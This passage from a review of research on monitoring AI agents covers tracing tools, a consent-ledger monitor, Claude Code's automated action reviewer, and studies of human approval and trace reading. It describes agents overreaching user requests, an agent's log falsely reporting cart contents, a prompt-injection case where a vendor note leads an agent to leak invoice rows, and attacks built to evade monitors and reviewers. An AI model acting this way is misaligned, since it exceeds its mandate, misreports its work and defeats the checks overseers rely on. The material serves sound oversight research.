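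The other two tests concerned wasted work. An agent built with CrewAI kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and AgentSight's second model identified the loop. In a team of six Claude Code subagents, the record showed agents waiting for each other because of locked files.

In all three tests, the researchers had set up the problem or gone looking for it. The results don't show how often AgentSight would raise a false alarm on harmless work or miss a better-hidden attack.

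Zheng and colleagues measured overhead by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with and without AgentSight. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for getting to know a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. They don't give the cost of the second model. The result is more useful for open frameworks because Claude Code is a closed product, so the method evidently doesn't need access to the source code. It does depend on the encryption library, and a program that encrypts its traffic another way would need a different probe. An operator also has to protect the decrypted messages, which are as sensitive as a trace with full content.

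Matching by time can link a process to the wrong agent. If two subagents start Python within half a second of each other, each process may seem to belong to either subagent. Zheng and colleagues say that combining their clues establishes causes definitively, but they don't report how often the matches were correct, even in the test with six agents.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) also combines a framework's records with those of the operating system, but links them more cautiously. It links a command to a process only if exactly one suitable process appears in the time window, which is three seconds by default, and it marks every link as inferred.

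This rule can fail when the real process is missing from the record. When Wong and Chen removed the right process in a controlled test and left a similar-looking one, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong process. Processes can go missing in practice because ExecWeave's portable version takes periodic snapshots. It caught processes lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it checked every half second.

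| | AgentTrace | AgentSight | ExecWeave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records from | Wrappers inside the agent's program | Encryption library and operating system | Framework and operating system |
| Tests | None reported | Three case studies | Controlled tests and one real AutoGen run, on Linux |
| Added running time | Not measured | 0.4–4.9% on three coding tasks | 62–409% on three file-heavy workloads |
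| Important gap | Programs started from a shell | No measured rate of wrong matches | Very short processes |

The overhead figures are not directly comparable. ExecWeave's workloads only handled files and started processes, and the worst figure comes from a job that took less than a tenth of a second without monitoring. A real agent spends much of its time waiting for a model, so the same monitoring work would add a smaller percentage to its running time.

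Local monitoring also covers only the machine it runs on. If the bill agent pays through a remote MCP server, AgentSight and ExecWeave can show that the agent contacted the server, but not what the server did with the request. Finding that out requires the server's own records and an identifier that links them to the agent's trace.

### What logging research covers

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Sixteen of them are mainly about how to record agents, including AgentTrace, AgentSight and Mishra and Sharad's gateway. The survey compares these 16 on where they record, what they keep and how they capture it.

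Most of the approaches record local operations well, including model calls, tool calls, inputs, outputs and timings. They record the links between agents and between system components less consistently. A log may fully describe what two agents did without showing that one was working for the other. Fewer approaches record the model's reasoning or the permissions behind an action.

The survey's explanation is that a recorder can observe an operation directly, but it can capture reasoning only if the model exposes it, and permission only if another part of the system attaches it to the action. This fits the OpenTelemetry conventions, which have no field for who approved a tool call. Most recorders also run inside the framework, and only a few of those also observe from outside it.

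The survey excludes industry documentation, so it describes research designs rather than what popular frameworks do. Its entries are mostly yes or no. For example, it lists AgentTrace as recording reasoning, though AgentTrace's developers report no tests. The comparison is a good guide to what researchers have tried to record, but not to how well they succeeded.

### A permitted email with forbidden contents

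Permissions are hardest to check when every step is allowed and only the combination is not. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user gives an agent supplier invoices to reconcile and tells it that the outside auditor may receive only summary totals.
2. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains hidden instructions.
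3. Following the note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`.
4. The agent asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. An approval prompt that shows only this request gives the user no reason to refuse it, and a permission rule that checks the tool and the recipient would allow it.

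The prototype that Hossain and colleagues built for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps a history of where the data in each file came from. A recorder that the agent can't change logs the calls the agent actually makes, and the ledger ignores the agent's own description of them. When the agent writes a new file after reading several inputs, the ledger applies a lineage rule:

L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

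L stands for an item's recorded ancestry. Under the rule, the new file inherits the ancestry of every input, whether or not the agent used all of them. The ancestry of `report.csv` therefore includes the raw invoice rows. If the agent renames the file or copies it into another one, the ancestry goes with it.

A file of totals has the same ancestors, though, because the totals come from the same rows. To tell the permitted file from the forbidden one, the monitor also has to know what the agent did with the rows, in this case whether it added them up or copied them. It compares that history with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts:

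- **Unknown:** the recorded history isn't complete enough to judge the action.
- **Violation:** the history is complete enough, and the action would break the user's restriction.
- **Allowed:** the history is complete enough, and the action would not break the restriction.

Sending `report.csv` is a violation. If the rows had first gone through a remote tool that the recorder couldn't observe, the verdict should be "unknown". A missing record neither proves harm nor justifies allowing the email to be sent, so the two verdicts should be kept separate.

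The same history also feeds an approval screen, which quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact file and recipient. One sentence explains that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and the reviewer can open the recorded events behind that explanation. The screen doesn't display a verdict, so the reviewer still has to notice that raw rows are not summary totals.

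### Testing the ledger with people

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six harmful and six legitimate, for 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
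| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The ledger, with the same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

About three quarters of the improvement came from giving people more information rather than from how the ledger arranged it. The last two screens contain the same facts, so only the difference between them measures the effect of the arrangement. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference.

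The ledger took somewhat less time than the log but twice as long as the short prompt. Someone who approves 40 actions a day would spend about 11 more minutes on them. That extra time seems worthwhile for payments and emails to outsiders, but not for routine file edits.

Even with the ledger, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The ledger didn't help when the violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such cases with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data moved through three or four files.

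Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so the participants were probably more alert than everyday reviewers. Other approval experiments examine this problem more directly. The statements on the ledger's screen were also always correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and suggest testing this next.

### Testing the monitor on its own

In the second part of the study, the monitor made the decisions without a person, blocking every action that received a verdict of violation or unknown. The agents were two small open-weight models, and their tasks covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

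| Agent | Gate | Harmful effects carried out | Legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 106 of 120 |

This is much stronger than the result with people. In a separate test of 120 points where an agent was about to break the user's restriction, the monitor detected 107 (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no further call to a language model.

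Hossain and colleagues also removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. Of 80 violations that depend on earlier steps, the full version caught 69. It caught 48 without the links between files, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. When the monitor no longer compared actions with the user's restriction, it caught 30 and its false alarms tripled, so general warnings about sensitive actions worked much less well than checking actions against what the user had ruled out.

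The 120 test points cover only 24 scenarios, each scripted in five versions. The monitor caught 60 of 80 when the researchers used an attack strategy designed to get around it, and the agent caused 12 harmful effects instead of six. The researchers fixed that strategy in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting theirs.

False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use. The monitor wrongly flagged five of 120 legitimate actions and returned unknown for two more. If one action in a thousand were harmful and these rates stayed the same, the gate would block nearly 60 legitimate actions for every harmful one. Routine actions may well be easier to judge than the test cases, which the researchers built to resemble attacks, but nobody has measured this. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, which would let some of the legitimate actions go ahead.

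### Services and tasks the monitors were not built for

There is very little evidence on how well these monitors work with unfamiliar services and tasks. Hossain and colleagues developed theirs on 12 pairs of scenarios and tested it on 24 others, so its results don't simply reflect memorised answers. But the new scenarios came from the same three areas of work. They say their definitions provide no guarantees for tools that are new to the monitor, side effects it can't observe or ambiguous restrictions.

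In the test that came closest to an unfamiliar service, part of the record was missing, and the monitor caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Because the gate blocked everything it couldn't assess, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. An operator who connects a new MCP server could face a similar choice between letting unexplained actions through and blocking a lot of ordinary work.

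The verdict of unknown protects the user only if the monitor detects that something is missing. Suppose a new tool converts a spreadsheet to PDF and also uploads a copy to the tool's maker. The recorder logs one file going in and another coming out, so the history looks complete and the monitor has nothing to flag.

The same AgentSight probes worked on Claude Code and on an agent built with CrewAI, so its recording doesn't depend on one framework. But one successful example isn't enough to show whether its second model can recognise unfamiliar attacks. ExecWeave's only complete run with a real agent used one version of AutoGen and one small local model.

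Even analysing another framework's logs can be difficult. The log survey by Wang and colleagues also compares methods for turning raw agent logs into a common structure. It found no information on whether several of these methods work on logs from other systems. One prototype, FOAP, uses a language model to convert events from different sources as they arrive, but it succeeded less often as the events became more varied. Records in a common format can still differ in meaning. Two frameworks may both log an action as "approved" even though one asked a person and the other only checked a rule.

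## Experiments on who catches a dangerous action

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands and the company's automated reviewer caught 89%. Automated reviewers do much worse when an action looks normal and is wrong only because of something the user never mentioned. People did much better in some other experiments than in Anthropic's.

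### One dangerous command among routine prompts

When Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A research vendor recruited them for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

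The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The automated reviewer judged the same commands and blocked 937. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

If either one could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone.

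Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate didn't change with the length of the session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the testers' two figures compare different people. Fatigue could explain the decline, but some of it could also reflect who reached the later prompts, because people who click through quickly get there sooner. Placing the command at random would rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers did so.

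The experiment also did not measure how often the reviewer blocks safe commands. Without that rate, the 89% means little, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

### What a study environment changes

The 13.6% figure probably underestimates how often people catch dangerous commands in their own work. The testers could reasonably assume that nothing in a study environment would cause real damage, whereas developers can lose their own database by approving a command that deletes it. Developers also know their own projects, so they may recognise that a harmless-looking server name belongs to the live system, which a stranger can't.

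Other features of the study may have made the testers look better. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps towards the user's goal. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts in everyday use, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the approved actions were dangerous.

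To match the reviewer on these commands, developers would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did. That seems unlikely for someone approving dozens of routine commands in an afternoon, but it is much more plausible for someone making a single change to a live database.

The finding about people probably carries over to open frameworks with similar prompts, but the 89% is specific to Claude Code's reviewer.

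### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It applies the user's permission rules and lets read-only operations, such as searching files, run without review. It ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
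2. It allows edits to files in the project folder, on the reasoning that users can inspect and reverse them with version control.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a separate model that first gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions are to block if in doubt.
4. If the first answer is to block, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

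The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier that an action is safe, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks some relevant facts. If the agent cancels a job with the number abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent got the number by looking up the user's jobs or guessed it. When Anthropic included the missing material, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's tests of overreach.

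More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside the company. Under further instructions for interpreting the user's request, anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish its changes. Anthropic warns in its current documentation that such a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a permission rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

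When automated review blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, usually without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and automated review resumes once the user approves an action. In a scripted run with no user to ask, Claude Code originally stopped at this point, but it now skips the blocked action and continues.

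This fallback prevents the agent from getting stuck, but the user has to decide about an action just after the reviewer has blocked several others. This may happen late in a long session, when the testers caught the fewest dangerous commands.

### Measured misses and false alarms

Before the tester experiment, Anthropic measured an earlier version of the reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A miss is a dangerous action that the reviewer allows, and a false alarm is a safe action that it blocks.

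| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the missed actions Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

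The 17% miss rate comes from only about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. An employee refused each of the 52 actions at the time, or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and a person may have caught some of the actions that the reviewer missed.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to give the classifier more context, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

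A separate test by Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automated review, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test is very weak evidence of the reviewer's effect. The results for OpenAI's Codex, whose framework is open, are more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated reviewer. The programmer Simon Willison, who had predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, wanted more independent confirmation of the Claude result (Willison (2026)).

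### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The expected number of misses is 10 times the miss rate, and the expected number of false alarms is 9,990 times the false alarm rate. Applying the measured rates gives:

| Who decides | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| A person, at the testers' average rate | 8.6 | Not measured |
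| A person, at the rate after 50 or more prompts | 9.5 | Not measured |
| The reviewer, at the rate in the tester experiment | 1.1 | About 40 |
| The reviewer, at the rate for real overreach | 1.7 | About 40 |
| The reviewer's first stage only | 0.7 | About 850 |

The last two rows show why Anthropic might accept a higher miss rate. The second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. If that action would delete a company's customer records, the operator might prefer the false alarms.

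At the rate from the tester experiment, the reviewer blocks about 49 actions, of which only nine are dangerous. More than 80% of its blocks are mistakes, even though it blocks only one in 250 safe actions, because safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one. After a false alarm in Claude Code, the agent usually just has to try another approach.

Having a person check those 49 blocked actions could undo most of the benefit of automated review. The testers refused only 137 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, and at that rate a person would approve seven or eight of the nine dangerous actions. However, people would probably be more careful with 49 prompts, each with a warning, than with 10,000.

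These calculations combine rates from different tests. The 0.4% rate may also be too low for shell commands, because Anthropic measured it on ordinary tool calls, and many of those probably run without reaching the classifier.

### People who write their own rules

People who get tired of approving actions could instead decide in advance what the agent may do. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, an airport trip and follow-up tasks. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

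One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and left the other ten to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approving each action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
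| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, rules written in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

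The rules had so little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules produced prompts for 199 overreach actions, and people approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, bringing the total that ran to 148.

"Ask" looks like a cautious compromise, and participants had good reason to choose it. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked purchases that the task required. For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule there would have blocked only overreach, but participants couldn't know that when they wrote their rules.

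It's less clear why this group approved so much more when asked. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompts, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even counting every automatic block, this group let 60% of overreaching actions run, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that anything they saw was already within safe limits, but Yan's experiment can't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so they evidently didn't notice the difference in protection.

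In the automated review group, the reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 5, referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so every one that ran had a person's approval. If the model had blocked actions instead of referring them, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

Approving overreach is sometimes reasonable. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. But people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In the group with rules, 56 overreach prompts were for actions that the participant had previously said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

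### Why people did so differently

People in Yan's first group refused about 60% of the bad actions, compared with 14% for the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Technical skill doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Yan excluded anyone who worked in software. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command, sometimes after dozens of routine ones.

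In the study of the Cumulative Consent Ledger, where half the requests were harmful, people with the simplest prompt refused 45%. The three studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but people may well notice a smaller share of bad actions when such actions are rare. Bad actions are probably rarer in everyday use than in any of these experiments.

### Ambiguous requests

Anthropic's testers and reviewer had to recognise commands that would be dangerous in almost any context. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 test tasks in which an action is fine only if it affects the right things. The tasks cover four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. A typical request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also contains similar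 jobs the agent should leave alone, including other people's.

Ji and colleagues ran the tasks in Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the answer key permitted. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the permitted actions.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier. This policy makes sense for ordinary source code, but the test projects also contained files that recorded the state of jobs and services. The classifier reviewed the other 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the permitted ones.

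The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. Ji and colleagues say their miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and two agents with open code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code:

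| Agent | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so comparing rows doesn't rank the reviewers fairly. It is more important to compare the two rates within each row. None of the three reviewers blocked unauthorised actions at a significantly higher rate than authorised ones. Codex's reviewer, for example, blocked 7% of unauthorised actions and 10% of authorised ones.

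The reviewers mostly lacked the information they needed to judge these actions. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership.

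Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent was allowed to act on. When the reviewers judged the same actions again, their miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and their false alarm rates fell to 2% or 3%. The sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, no agent proposed an unauthorised action.

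Switching to a stronger model didn't help in the same way. With the original requests, Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 unauthorised actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to answer the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On other tasks, where all the actions were safe, the switch raised false alarms from 23 of 224 to 134.

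Clear limits didn't always stop the reviewer from approving actions either. In one run with the added sentence, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them. In nearly all 16 cases, its explanation described the action as reversible or limited in scope.

The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would forget some limits and get others wrong. Yang and colleagues didn't test how much protection would remain in that case.

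### When to ask a person

The best argument for asking people is that they know things they haven't written down. Someone who asks an agent to cancel "the stale jobs" usually knows that it should leave a colleague's jobs alone, while the automated reviewer has to guess. None of these experiments had people judge the AmPermBench actions, so they don't directly compare people with the automated reviewer on tasks where people have this advantage.

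They can use that knowledge only if the prompt shows whose jobs the agent would cancel. More informative prompts helped in the Cumulative Consent Ledger study.

A widely used automated reviewer could also make the same mistake for thousands of users, such as misreading a common request as permission to delete something. People are less likely to all make the same mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

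The case for automated review is that few people can give every prompt the attention it needs. The automated reviewer caught 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and it did as well late in a session as at the start. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may choose different settings for different kinds of work.

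The evidence favours automated review for long runs with many routine commands. A person's approval is more useful for a few consequential actions, such as sending a payment or changing a live system, where the prompt can show exactly what will happen. Claude Code lets users require prompts for particular actions while the automated reviewer handles the rest. A blocking rule is safer than either kind of review for actions that should never happen.

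### Open frameworks with automated review

At least three open agents offer automated review. It is optional in OpenClaw and Codex CLI, and Qwen Code added an LLM classifier in version 0.16.0 in May 2026, according to its weekly update. The table compares the three agents, based on OpenClaw's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*.

| Agent | Main information the reviewer receives | After repeated refusals |
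| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex CLI | User and agent messages, tool calls and results, but no hidden reasoning | Stops the turn after 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Qwen Code | User messages and tool calls, but no results | Asks the user after 3 in a row |
| OpenClaw | The command, its location and a technical analysis of it | Asks the user after 3 in a row on the main machine |

Codex's reviewer judges only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as those that cross the sandbox's limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 needed review, and under manual approval each would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals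 the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic examples of overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, compared with the 7% that Codex's reviewer blocked on AmPermBench. The tests used different models, but the type of action probably explains more of the gap, because deleting the wrong person's old files looks less alarming than leaking a password. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

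Qwen Code's reviewer is stricter with MCP tools. By default it receives only the tool's name, so it blocks most calls. Sending only the name keeps passwords and private files away from the reviewer, but the blocked calls may lead users to allow a whole tool permanently. Calls to that tool would then skip the reviewer.

Yang and colleagues used the public code of Qwen Code's reviewer to build a common test for nine models. With the original, incomplete requests, the models' miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. So an operator who switches the reviewer to a cheaper or locally run model can't assume the published results still apply.

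## Experiments on finding faults by reading traces

An operator who misses a bad action at the approval prompt can still look for it in the trace. In experiments, people who checked an agent's finished work missed around half of its mistakes, often while feeling confident. Language models are better at finding faults in the traces of failed runs than they were in 2025, but on long runs the best method in a recent comparison found the exact step that went wrong only about a quarter of the time.

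### Reading a trace by hand

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, an open-source Microsoft agent that browses the web. Its trace shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents.

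In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. Even so, many of the results were wrong:

| Task | Wrong results |
| --- | --- |
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 1 of 9 |
| Save all of a website's tuna appetizers to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. In the pizza run that went wrong, the log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

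The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 s |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 390 s |
| Checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 s |

Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of these differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent opened the right page but not that the agent misread it.

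For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the other four.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers.

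Participants took 230 seconds to catch a mistake with the new display and 271 with the old one. When they missed a mistake, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, and the difference in time is compatible with no effect.

The green ticks could explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Software that generated such checklists from the same account would repeat the error. Many participants also redid the task in a browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't check that thoroughly in everyday life.

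### Defects that pass the tests

An agent's mistakes are harder to find when its work has already passed an automatic check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. The users described checking less when they were busy, when little was at stake, or after the AI had done well several times. Some didn't notice that they had stopped checking until they saw an obvious error, such as a citation to an article that didn't exist.

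The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. In the remaining two, a test failed and a comment explained the problem. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants easily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

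The researchers also recorded how far each check got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did more than run the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, which had little chance of exposing the problem. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not have. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it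 meant.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the defects they fixed as on those they didn't, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Either the feedback or practice could explain this. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

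The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. People reviewing open-source coding agents would probably make the same kinds of mistakes, because the mistakes depended on the reviewer and the tests rather than on the framework.

### Agents' reports of their own work

A user may read only the agent's closing message and never open the trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what the agent planned, the tool calls the framework logged, and the agent's final report in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, which is closed-source, and most of the rest used open-source agents such as OpenCode, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

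The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Any summary leaves things out, so this number alone is no reason for concern, but a user who reads only the report cannot see most of what happened.

To compare plans with logs, the researchers reduced both to sequences of six action types, such as read, write and execute. They measured divergence as:

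Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

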